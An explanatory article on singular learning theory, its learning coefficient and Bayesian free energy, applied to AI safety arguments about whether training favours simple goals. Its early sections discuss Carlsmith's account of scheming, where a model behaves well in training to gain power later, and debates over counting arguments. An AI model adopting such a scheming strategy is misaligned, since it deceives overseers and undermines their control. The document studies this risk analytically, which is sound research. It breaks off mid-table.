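# Singular learning theory as a measure of complexity in arguments about what training selects

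## The argument from simplicity about learned goals

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can give the same predictions. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the allowed error shrinks. Some AI safety researchers treat the coefficient as a measure of how complex a network's solution is.

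Most arguments in AI safety about what a network will learn use a different measure of simplicity, usually the length of a solution's shortest description, typically as a computer program. They start from the observation that training tends to find simple solutions, then predict which goals an advanced AI system would acquire. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines one such prediction, that a system might behave well in training in order to gain power later. If program length is the wrong measure of simplicity for neural networks, these predictions may change.

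### Weights, functions and priors

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of data. The training distribution is the distribution of inputs over which developers average the loss. Two networks can have the same loss on this distribution but behave differently on inputs from outside it.

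The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings can give the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function.

A Bayesian prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data arrive, and the posterior is that distribution updated on the data. A prior over a network's weights also determines a prior over functions, in which a function's probability is the total probability of the weight settings that compute it. A function that very many settings compute therefore starts with a high probability, even if nobody designed the network to compute it.

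### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine U, that is, a machine able to run any program:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a million digits that repeats 01 has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list of flips can print them.

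The Solomonoff prior uses this idea to make predictions. It gives each program p the weight 2^(−length(p)), so every extra bit halves the weight, and the probability of a sequence is the sum of the weights of the programs whose output begins with it. Suppose the data so far are 01 repeated ten times. One program prints 01 forever and takes, say, 10 bits. Another prints 01 ten times and then only 1s, and takes 15 bits because it also has to encode the number ten and a second rule. Both fit the data perfectly, but the shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight. If these were the only two candidates, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be 32/33, or about 97%.

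Program length depends on the machine, but any universal machine can emulate any other, so switching machines changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed constant (the invariance theorem). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that this constant can matter. Although the difference per digit between two machines chosen in advance vanishes as the sequence grows, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference for one particular sequence as large as one likes. Goals are particular objects too, so the theorem is little help in determining which of two goals is simpler.

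### The argument in four premises

The argument from simplicity runs as follows.

1. Many goals fit the training data equally well.
2. Training prefers the simpler of the solutions that fit.
3. Simplicity is description length.
4. Goal A has a shorter description than goal B.

So training favours A. ("Prefers" and "favours" are shorthand: training ends at such solutions more often.)

Carlsmith illustrates premise 1 with a system that developers reward for getting gold coins, where coins are the only gold things in the training data. A system that pursues gold coins and one that pursues anything made of gold earn the same reward in training. They behave differently only when they encounter something else made of gold, such as a gold star.

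Premise 2 is an empirical claim, with decent evidence for some version of it. Mingard and colleagues, whose work Sterkenburg discusses, gave an untrained, fully connected network random weights and looked at which Boolean functions it computed. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated with a standard compression algorithm. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) studies trained networks. It models learning as two-part compression, where the total description length is the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the networks moved from simple, spurious features to complex ones as the amount of data grew, following the same path as an optimal compressor. In this model, a more complex hypothesis can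 give a shorter total description when there is more data. But when two goals fit all the data equally well, as premise 1 supposes, the data takes the same number of bits under both, so the totals can differ only in the bits needed to state the hypothesis.

Premise 3 defines simplicity, which connects premises 2 and 4. An experimenter who tests premise 2 uses a practical measure of simplicity, such as the size of a compressed file. A theorist who asserts premise 4 usually relies on a sense of how many words or lines of code it would take to describe a goal. The conclusion follows only if both mean the same thing by "simple".

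Premise 4 is the most open, because people fill in A and B in opposite ways. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a hopeful version. Human feedback on a model's behaviour contains errors, but it may be close enough to what people want that the intended behaviour is the simplest fit to the feedback. A bias towards simplicity would then correct the errors. The pessimistic version has the same first three premises.

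### Carlsmith's simplicity argument for scheming

Carlsmith defines scheming as a strategy in which a model that understands its own training process seeks high reward in training so that it or other AIs can gain power later. He put the probability of substantial scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans, trained with the standard methods of the time. He lowered this to about 20% in a February 2024 talk.

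The simplicity argument for scheming compares models that would all do well in training. One might pursue exactly the goal its developers specified, another a close proxy for it, and a third the reward itself. Each of these models needs a fairly particular goal, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training serves them all. So if training selects for simple goals, there are far more possible schemer goals, and the simplest of them is probably simpler than the intended goal. This is premise 4, with the simplest schemer goal as A.

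Carlsmith says discussions of this argument are "often problematically vague" about what simplicity is and how SGD selects for it. He distinguishes three meanings of simplicity.

- Rewriting simplicity is the length of the code one would need to write out, in a language like Python, the algorithm that the weights implement. He finds this notion in the work of the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. It is a close relative of Kolmogorov complexity and likewise depends on the choice of language.
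- Parameter simplicity is, roughly, how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith leans towards this one, since parameters are a resource that SGD really has to deal with, but he leaves open how to measure it.
- Trivial simplicity equates "simpler" with "more probable beforehand". Premise 2 then becomes true by definition and predicts nothing.

SGD might select for simplicity in two ways. A simpler goal could free parameters for other uses and so raise the reward, or SGD could have a bias towards simple solutions in addition to selecting for reward. Carlsmith finds the first explanation more compelling.

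He then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save. He supposes that a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them to encode concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty and reward to do well in training. A schemer can save parameters only in how the model's motivation points to one concept it already has instead of another. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, an efficient code needs 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, pointing to the simplest adequate non-schemer goal takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

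Whether 50 bits is small depends on how premise 2 works. It is a negligible share of the model's capacity, and freeing 50 parameters would hardly improve the reward. But under the Solomonoff prior, each bit halves the probability, so 50 bits make a goal about a quadrillion times less probable. Carlsmith does not assume that SGD weighs models this way, but his estimate will not reassure anyone who does.

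Carlsmith is also sceptical of what the argument predicts. If SGD selected very hard for simple goals, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the training was about. A model trained entirely on gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. He grants that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things equal, but he thinks the difference may be quite small, and he gives the argument little independent weight.

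### The dispute over counting

What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument is closely related but does not rely on simplicity. Its premise is that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and its conclusion is that SGD will probably select a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this inference in the 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by using reasoning of the same form to reach a conclusion known to be false. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers, with 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. Given 992 training examples, about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all of them, and the share of these functions that also gets more than half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. By the logic of counting, the network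 should almost certainly memorise its examples and fail on everything else, but in practice such networks generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the functions with some property does not show that SGD will probably produce one of them.

That is a good objection to the strict version, but it doesn't settle how likely scheming is, because the failure of an argument for a conclusion isn't evidence against the conclusion.

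Carlsmith relies on a "hazy" counting argument rather than the strict version. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and nobody understands the biases of SGD well, so he thinks the possibility deserves real weight until somebody gives a reason against it. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled. His report already points out that the strict version treats SGD as if it drew models uniformly at random, which he compares to guessing where Bob had dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where he ate. He also notes that a large count can be easy to overcome. If there were 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of training at least halved the remaining candidates, 100 extra steps would be enough, which is not many in a large training run. The halving works against schemers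 only if something in the reward or in SGD's biases favours non-schemers.

Pope had raised a related objection when the report came out. An image generator could, in principle, draw a llama in its early layers, erase it, and then draw what the user asked for. Nobody expects this, even though there are a great many possible llamas, because each additional computation constrains the weights that perform it. Far more weight settings leave the early layers random than make them draw any llama. Pope expected the same kind of count to disfavor schemers, which have to do extra reasoning. Carlsmith saw this as a version of his own argument that the extra reasoning would put schemers at a disadvantage, and thought a counting argument against schemers could be a productive way to frame it.

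Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said his own arguments had always concerned either parameter settings or the Solomonoff prior. The addition example refutes neither approach. A function that memorises 992 sums and answers at random elsewhere has an extremely long description, so a prior over programs gives it almost no probability, and a count of parameter settings need not resemble a count of functions. But the two approaches can give different results, and Hubinger accepted that nobody yet understands parameter space well enough to count effectively in it.

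### The premises that singular learning theory affects

Singular learning theory provides a way to do that counting, by measuring volume. The simpler of two solutions in premise 3 would then be the one with the lower learning coefficient, whatever the length of its program. This would also give a definite meaning to Carlsmith's parameter simplicity, for which he gave no measure.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) disputes that volume is the more basic notion, and treats the idea that solutions which generalise well occupy a large volume as a consequence of simplicity bias. It argues that volume alone cannot explain why a solution generalises, because that depends on data outside the training set. This objection has less force against volume as a measure of which solutions are probable under a prior over weights, and the argument about goals relies only on that use of volume.

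Changing premise 3 leaves premise 1 intact but may affect premises 2 and 4. The evidence that training prefers simple solutions comes largely from measures based on compression, and it does not necessarily apply to the learning coefficient. The ranking of goals could also change. A goal with a short description might need many weights set precisely, while a goal with a longer description might leave the weights more freedom, in which case the new measure would favour B. *Patterning* (2026) points to an extension of singular learning theory to reinforcement learning as a way to work out when training may prefer misaligned policies.

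## The learning coefficient and the Bayesian free energy

To use volume as a measure of simplicity, one first has to decide which weights to count. Singular learning theory counts the weights that do nearly as well as the best ones. Let L(w) be the loss of the weights w, averaged over the data distribution, and let w* be the best weights in the region of weight space under study. The excess loss of w is

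D(w) = L(w) − L(w*)

The loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct output. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. V(ε) is the volume of the weights in the region that have an excess loss of at most ε.

### The volume law

Sumio Watanabe, the Japanese mathematician who developed singular learning theory, showed that for small ε the volume follows the law

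V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number, at least 1, and c is a positive constant. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out, and halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. For λ = 50, that is a factor of about a quadrillion. A solution with a lower λ keeps more volume around it as the tolerance tightens, and in this sense it is simpler.

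In a regular model, different weights give different predictions, and any small change in the weights changes the predictions to first order. The loss around the best weights is therefore a quadratic bowl in all d weights. The weights with excess loss below ε fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε in every direction, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and the learning coefficient λ is d/2. In *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe (1999) proved that 2λ is smaller than d for singular models such as neural networks.

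### Four examples with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1, so the possible settings fill a square of area 4.

When D = w₁² + w₂², the weights with D ≤ ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

When **D = w₁²**, the second weight has no effect on the loss. The good weights form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, with area 4√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

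A model with output w₁w₂x has loss **D = w₁²w₂²**, up to a constant factor, when the correct output is always 0. The good weights satisfy |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, w₂ can take any value when w₁ is below √ε, which gives an area of √ε. For larger w₁, w₂ can go up to √ε/w₁, and integrating this from √ε to 1 adds √ε log(1/√ε). The four quarters together have area 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

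**D = w₁²w₂⁴.** The condition is |w₁|w₂² ≤ √ε. The same calculation gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

| Excess loss | λ | m | Share of the square with D ≤ 10⁻⁴ | Share with D ≤ 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.10% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 19% | 2.0% |

For w₁² + w₂² and w₁², λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. There are two such directions in the disc and one in the strip, so λ is 1 and 1/2 respectively.

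Counting fails for the two products. In both, the weights with zero excess loss form a cross made of the two axes. The cross is one-dimensional, which leaves one direction in which the loss rises, so the count gives λ = 1/2. That is wrong for w₁²w₂⁴, and for w₁²w₂² it misses the logarithm. Counting the directions without curvature at the centre of the cross is worse, because all second derivatives are zero there and the count gives λ = 0.

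The reason differs in each case. With w₁²w₂², moving from the centre of the cross along either axis does not raise the loss, but moving along both at once does. The extra volume in the corners of the cross produces the logarithm. Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, describes neural networks as having weight settings like the centre of the cross, around which the set of equally good weights is not a smooth surface. With w₁²w₂⁴, the loss rises only as the fourth power of w₂ along the whole line w₂ = 0, so the strip around that line has a width proportional to ε^(1/4), which is much larger than √ε for small ε.

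Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, gives two rules for such cases. If the excess loss is a sum of terms that depend on separate groups of weights, its learning coefficient is the sum of theirs. If it is a product of such terms, its learning coefficient is the smallest of theirs. A single weight has λ = 1/2 if its loss is w² and λ = 1/4 if it is w⁴, so w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. For w₁²w₂², the two coefficients are equal, which makes m = 2.

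The rules also handle an example with three weights, a, b and c, which Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, takes from a small neural network:

D = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴

Replacing the coordinate c with s = ab + c leaves all volumes unchanged and turns the excess loss into s² + a²b⁴. The two rules then give λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Half the number of weights would be 3/2. Counting flat directions would give 1, because the weights with zero excess loss form two lines in three-dimensional space.

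Most networks need a more general method. A theorem by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that there are new coordinates u in which the excess loss is a product of even powers, with u_j raised to the power 2k_j. Changing coordinates also stretches volumes, by a factor proportional to the product of the |u_j|, each raised to a power h_j. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. If the region needs several coordinate systems, λ is the smallest value in any of them, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it in a single system. For example, if the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², we can set w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂. The excess loss becomes u₁²(1 + u₂²), and volumes stretch by |u₁|. So h = 1 and k = 1 for u₁, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

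### The local learning coefficient

A network's loss usually has many minima, and the argument about goals compares particular solutions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) therefore defines the coefficient at a single setting of the weights. Let w* be a local minimum of the average loss, and let B be a closed ball around it, small enough that no weights inside have a lower loss than w*. V(ε) is now the volume of the weights in B with excess loss below ε. The exponent in the volume law for this V(ε) is the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ(w*), and the power of the logarithm gives the local multiplicity, m(w*). If w* is a global minimum and B covers the whole weight space, the LLC equals Watanabe's original global coefficient.

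The LLC is a property of a particular setting of the weights, and two settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs. If a model outputs w₁w₂²x and the correct output is always 0, its excess loss is w₁²w₂⁴, up to a constant factor. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0) both make the output zero for every x. The loss rises as w₁² near the first setting, which gives an LLC of 1/2, and as w₂⁴ near the second, which gives an LLC of 1/4.

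The exponent also depends on the radius of the ball. If the ball around (0, 1/2) had a radius above 1/2, it would include part of the line w₂ = 0, and the exponent for the whole ball would be 1/4. When Lau and colleagues connect the LLC to Bayesian learning, they exclude such cases by requiring that no equally good weights in the ball have a lower LLC than w*. The global coefficient is the smallest LLC among the best weights.

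For large networks, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near w*, because an exact calculation is almost never possible.

### The free energy of a region

The learning coefficient matters for the argument about goals because it helps determine how probable a region of weight space is after Bayesian updating. Let L_n(w) be the average loss of w on n samples. The weights w then assign the data a probability of exp(−nL_n(w)). Averaging this over a region R with the prior density φ(w) gives the region's contribution to the total probability of the data:

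Z_n(R) = ∫_R exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The free energy of the region is F_n(R) = −log Z_n(R). By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of R is proportional to Z_n(R), so a region whose free energy is 10 nats lower than another's is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable under the posterior.

The formula for the free energy follows in four steps.

1. Take the factor exp(−nL_n(w*)) out of the integral. It contributes nL_n(w*) to the free energy. What remains in the integral is exp(−n × excess loss on the sample), weighted by the prior.
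2. Replace the excess loss on the sample by D(w), the excess loss on the data distribution. The two differ by random noise, and Watanabe's proof shows that under the theorem's assumptions the noise changes the free energy only by an amount that does not grow with n.
3. The factor exp(−nD(w)) is close to 1 where D(w) is far below 1/n and close to 0 where it is far above. So the integral is roughly the volume of weights with excess loss below 1/n, that is, V(1/n), up to a constant factor.
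4. By the volume law, V(1/n) is about c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F_n(R) = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

The disc is an easy check. The integral of exp(−n(w₁² + w₂²)) over the whole plane is π/n, and its negative logarithm is log n − log π, so the coefficient of log n is 1.

Smaller differences in loss matter as the amount of data grows. With n samples, an excess loss of 1/n per sample adds up to one nat, so weights with less excess loss than this remain about as probable as w*. As n grows, fewer weights meet this condition, and λ log n is the amount this shrinkage adds to the free energy. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a 2025 paper, also interprets λ log n as the length of a code.

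In a regular model λ = d/2, and the first two terms become nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n. This is the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978 to choose between models. It adds the same penalty, (1/2) log n, for every parameter.

### What the constant contains

The last term is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with n. Watanabe shows that it converges in distribution to a random variable, so it still varies between datasets. It also depends on the prior and the shape of the region.

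The prior enters through −log φ(w*). A normal prior centred on zero with variance 1 adds half the squared length of w* to the free energy, so solutions with large weights start at a disadvantage. The prior normally does not change λ, provided that it is positive at w*. But Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at the singular points. With that prior, λ is at least d/2 in singular models, so they lose their advantage over regular models.

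The shape of the region affects the free energy through c. If the excess loss is w₁² + 100w₂² instead of w₁² + w₂², the disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area. The free energy is then higher by log 10, about 2.3 nats, at every n, though λ is 1 in both cases. If swapping units produces N separate copies of a solution in the region, the volume is N times as large and the free energy is lower by log N.

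In a large network these contributions can add up. If two solutions have the same λ but one is 100 times as steep in a thousand directions, the steeper one's free energy is about 2,300 nats higher. With 54,500 samples, where log n is about 10.9, a difference in λ of about 211 would have the same effect. For any fixed pair of regions, the λ log n term eventually outweighs the constant, but this can require a great deal of data.

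### Expected generalisation error

The free energy also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. The generalisation error is the average gap, in nats, between the log probability that the true distribution assigns to a new sample and the log probability that the learner assigns to it. Watanabe shows that its expected value is the amount by which one more sample raises the expected free energy, minus the entropy of the data, which no learner can avoid. The λ log n term rises by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n. So if the data are realizable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces their true distribution exactly, the expected error is about

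λ/n

A network with 10,000 weights and λ = 500 has an expected error of about λ/n = 0.01 nats after n = 50,000 samples. A regular model of the same size has λ = 5,000, so its expected error is ten times as large. If no weights reproduce the true distribution, the error of the best weights is added to λ/n.

This result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, not to those of a single trained network, and it assumes standard Bayesian updating. If one gives the data more or less weight than Bayes' rule does, the error also depends on the singular fluctuation, which reflects how much the probability of a data point varies across the posterior.

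### Competition between two regions

Suppose the posterior is concentrated in two regions, A and B. The best weights in B have a loss lower by 0.01 nats per sample, but λ is higher by 50. Leaving out the smaller terms, the free energies are equal when

0.01n = 50 log n

which happens at n of about 54,500. Below that, A has the lower free energy. With 10,000 samples, B's better fit is worth 100 nats, while its higher λ costs 50 × 9.21, or about 460 nats. So A is ahead by 360 nats and has practically all of the posterior probability. With 100,000 samples, the better fit is worth 1,000 nats and the higher λ costs about 576, so B has practically all of it.

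The switch is sudden because, near the crossover, each extra sample moves the log odds about 0.009 nats towards B, so a thousand more samples turn even odds into almost 9,000 to 1. A constant term would shift the crossover. If A's constant were 100 nats lower, the switch would come at about 65,400 samples. The crossover also varies between datasets, because the formula uses the loss on the sample.

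Statisticians have long used free energy to compare separate models, such as a small network and a larger one. The same comparison applies to regions of a single network's weight space, each with its own best loss and λ. Bayesian updating moves the probability to the region with the lowest free energy, without anyone having to compute the free energies, so the literature calls this internal model selection. The other regions have little effect on the free energy of the whole network. With R regions, it is at most log R nats below that of the best region, which is less than 7 nats for a thousand regions.

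The region with the most posterior probability may not be the one that predicts best. In the example, B's higher λ adds 50/n to its expected error, which is less than its 0.01-nat advantage once n exceeds 5,000. The posterior does not move to B until n reaches about 54,500. Between these sample sizes, almost all of the probability lies in the region that predicts worse. Watanabe points out more generally that minimising free energy and minimising generalisation error can select different regions.

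### A crossover in a small network

The formula becomes exact only as n goes to infinity, but a crossover happens at a finite n. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan that it had been reasonable to doubt such transitions even for toy systems, because the lower-order terms are unknown and could prevent them.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction on a network with 18 weights that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the inputs. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane. In the solutions that matter here, the tips of the arrows form either a regular pentagon, which represents five of the inputs, or a regular hexagon, which represents all six.

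For both of these solutions, λ is half the number of directions that change the loss. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that do, so λ = 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions, because the sixth arrow and its bias can move without affecting the loss, so λ = 7. The pentagon's loss is 0.06874, compared with 0.04819 for the hexagon.

Chen and colleagues used a normal prior, which adds about 2.75 nats to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's. With this constant, the formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 samples; without it, the prediction is about 445. They then drew weights from the actual posterior, using ten datasets for each sample size, and found the switch between 600 and 700 samples. That is a good match for an asymptotic formula at such a small n, although they assumed without proof that the prior accounts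 for most of the constant. Below 400 samples, their method of sorting the sampled weights into polygons became unreliable, so the experiment gives little evidence about transitions there.

### Regions with equal loss

In premise 1 of the argument from simplicity, two goals fit the training data equally well. If the two solutions make the same predictions on the training data, the terms proportional to n cancel. To leading order, their free energies then differ by Δλ log n, where Δλ is the difference in λ, so the odds in favour of the solution with the lower λ are about n^Δλ. With a million samples, a difference of 1 gives odds of a million to one. Under the Solomonoff prior, by contrast, the odds between two programs that fit the data equally well stay the same however much data arrives.

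If the λs are equal too, the solution with the higher multiplicity m has a small advantage. With a million samples, a difference of 1 in m multiplies its posterior odds by about 14.

The constant can reverse the order when n is small. Suppose A and B have equal loss, and B's λ is higher by 10 but its constant is lower by 100 nats. B has more posterior probability until log n reaches 10, at about 22,000 samples, and A has more after that. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) distinguishes transitions like this one, in which λ falls while the loss stays the same, from those in which λ rises and the loss falls. If two goals fit the data equally well but the constants favor the one with the higher λ, the other becomes more probable only once n is large enough for the λ log n term to outweigh the difference in constants.

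### The assumptions of the theorem

The free energy formula rests on the following assumptions, which Watanabe and Lau and colleagues set out in more technical form.

- The samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The weights lie in a closed and bounded set, whose boundary is given by analytic functions. (An analytic function equals its own power series near every point.)
- The log probability that the model assigns to the data is an analytic function of the weights, so the average loss is analytic too.
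- The prior is the product of a smooth positive function and an analytic function that is nowhere negative. For the prior to leave λ unchanged, it must also be positive at the best weights.
- All of the best weights in the region give the same predictions.
- The variance is relatively finite. For each setting of the weights, take the log of the ratio between the probability that the best weights assign to a sample and the probability that this setting assigns to it. The mean of this quantity is D(w), and the mean of its square must be at most a constant times D(w). This and the previous condition hold automatically if the data are realizable.
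- The number of weights stays fixed while n goes to infinity. Here n counts samples, not training steps, a distinction that Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, make explicit when they apply the theory to a network that trains on a fixed dataset. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version of the theory for finite n.

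## How the measure differs from parameter counts, flatness and code length

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters. For a regular model, the learning coefficient λ adds nothing to this count, because it is d/2 for any data and at any minimum. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that in a singular model, λ and m replace d/2 and 1, so the simpler solution is the one with the smaller λ, even if it has more weights. Lau and colleagues point out that engineers can often delete many of a trained network's weights, or train a much smaller network to imitate it, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much information the network contains.

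Unlike d/2, λ depends on the data. The model with output w₁w₂²x has two weights, so d/2 = 1 whatever the data. When the correct output is always 0, λ = 1/4. When the correct output is x/8, the best weights are those with w₁w₂² = 1/8. These form smooth curves, and the loss rises quadratically on either side, so λ = 1/2.

### Flatness

Another common measure of simplicity is flatness, or how gently the loss rises around a solution. Researchers usually compute it from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in perpendicular directions. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) notes that there is no agreed definition of flatness. Some researchers use the largest eigenvalue or the sum of them all (the trace), while others use their product (the determinant).

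The determinant has the most direct link to the free energy. In a regular model,

F_n = nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constant

where H is the Hessian at w*. Curvature therefore affects only a term that doesn't grow with n. For example, the determinant for w₁² + 100w₂² is 100 times the determinant for w₁² + w₂², and half the logarithm of 100 is the 2.3 nats by which their free energies differ. All minima of a regular model have the same λ, so curvature is a sensible way to compare them.

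The formula breaks down in a singular model because a single direction without curvature makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Leaving out the flat directions solves the problem for the excess loss w₁², where the second weight has no effect on the loss. It doesn't work for w₁²w₂⁴ at the setting (1/2, 0), where the Hessian is zero, as it would be if neither weight affected the loss, but the LLC is 1/4.

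In a real network it may not be clear which directions to leave out. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) computes all the Hessian eigenvalues for five small recurrent networks with 4,611 weights each. A few directions carry almost all of the curvature, which is about as concentrated as if 23 directions shared it equally. But the remaining eigenvalues shrink gradually across nine orders of magnitude, with no clear break between sharp and flat directions, so the number that count as flat depends on the threshold chosen.

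Very small eigenvalues are a problem for λ too. If none of the 4,611 eigenvalues is exactly zero, the LLC is 4,611/2, as in a regular model, however small some of them are. But along a direction with a curvature of 10⁻⁸, the weights can move about 14 units before the excess loss reaches one millionth. A million samples could hardly distinguish such a direction from a flat one. The exponent λ describes learning from n samples only if the volume law is accurate at excess losses of about 1/n.

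### Rescaling the weights

Flatness can change even when the function stays the same. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Dinh and colleagues, who showed that a network's symmetries can make any solution that fits the data sharper or flatter without changing its loss. For example, a model with output w₁w₂x and excess loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 1/10). The largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second, while the LLC is 1/2 at both.

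Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss. Near w*, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants. This can alter the constant c in the volume law, but not λ or m. The proof relies on the limit of small ε, and the volume at any fixed ε can change.

*On the geometry of flat minima* points out that the set of weights in this example where (w₁w₂ − 1)² is below ε has infinite area, because it follows a hyperbola out to infinity. Singular learning theory keeps the volume finite by restricting the weights to a bounded region. Enlarging the region includes more of the hyperbola, which increases c but leaves λ at 1/2.

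Flatness can still be informative despite the symmetries. Vardhan studies two-layer networks that learn functions of a few linear combinations of the inputs, and measures flatness by the trace. In this setting, being among the flattest solutions that fit the data is linked to generalising well. A natural class of solutions that generalise badly cannot get close to the minimum trace, however the symmetries are used to change their weights. In the example with output w₁w₂x, the trace is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and this minimum value depends on the function rather than on any one setting of the weights.

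### A code with shorter names for larger volumes

Description length is more closely related to λ than flatness is. In a two-part code, a sender transmits a hypothesis and then the data, encoded with the probabilities the hypothesis assigns to them. The sender chooses the hypothesis that minimizes the total length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes a difficulty with using such codes for neural networks. The sender has to round the weights, and the choice of precision affects the total length.

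In a regular model, rounding each weight to a precision of about 1/√n works well. Finer rounding lengthens the code for the weights and hardly shortens the code for the data, while much coarser rounding lengthens the code for the data by more than it saves on the weights. At a precision of 1/√n, each weight takes about ½ log n nats, so d weights take about (d/2) log n.

In a singular model, this code wastes bits on differences between weights that barely affect the predictions. In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues constructed a code that avoids the waste. They measured its redundancy R_n, the number of nats by which the whole message exceeds one that encodes the data with their true distribution. For realizable data, they proved that a two-part code can achieve

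R_n = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a term that does not grow with n

The code works as follows.

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of hypotheses. Every hypothesis that the network can express must be within about 1/n nats per sample of one on the list.
2. They give each listed hypothesis a name. Its length is minus the logarithm of the share of weight space whose predictions are within about 1/n nats of that hypothesis. A hypothesis that fills more volume therefore gets a shorter name. A code with these lengths exists as long as the shares add up to at most 1, so the listed hypotheses must be far enough apart that their neighbourhoods overlap little.
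3. The sender finds the hypothesis that fits the data best and transmits the name of the nearest one on the list. This hypothesis differs from the true distribution by an amount of order 1/n per sample, so over n samples the data part is too long by an amount that doesn't grow with n.
4. By the volume law, as in the derivation of the free energy, the length of the name is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a constant.

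The tolerance has to be of order 1/n. If it were g times as large, describing the parameters would take λ log g fewer nats, but encoding the data could take about g more, which outweighs the saving when g is large.

The table gives the length of the name in bits for each of the four excess losses with two weights, at two tolerances. The prior is uniform over the square.

| Excess loss | λ | Bits at tolerance 10⁻⁴ | Bits at tolerance 10⁻⁸ | Bits added |
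|---|---|---|---|---|
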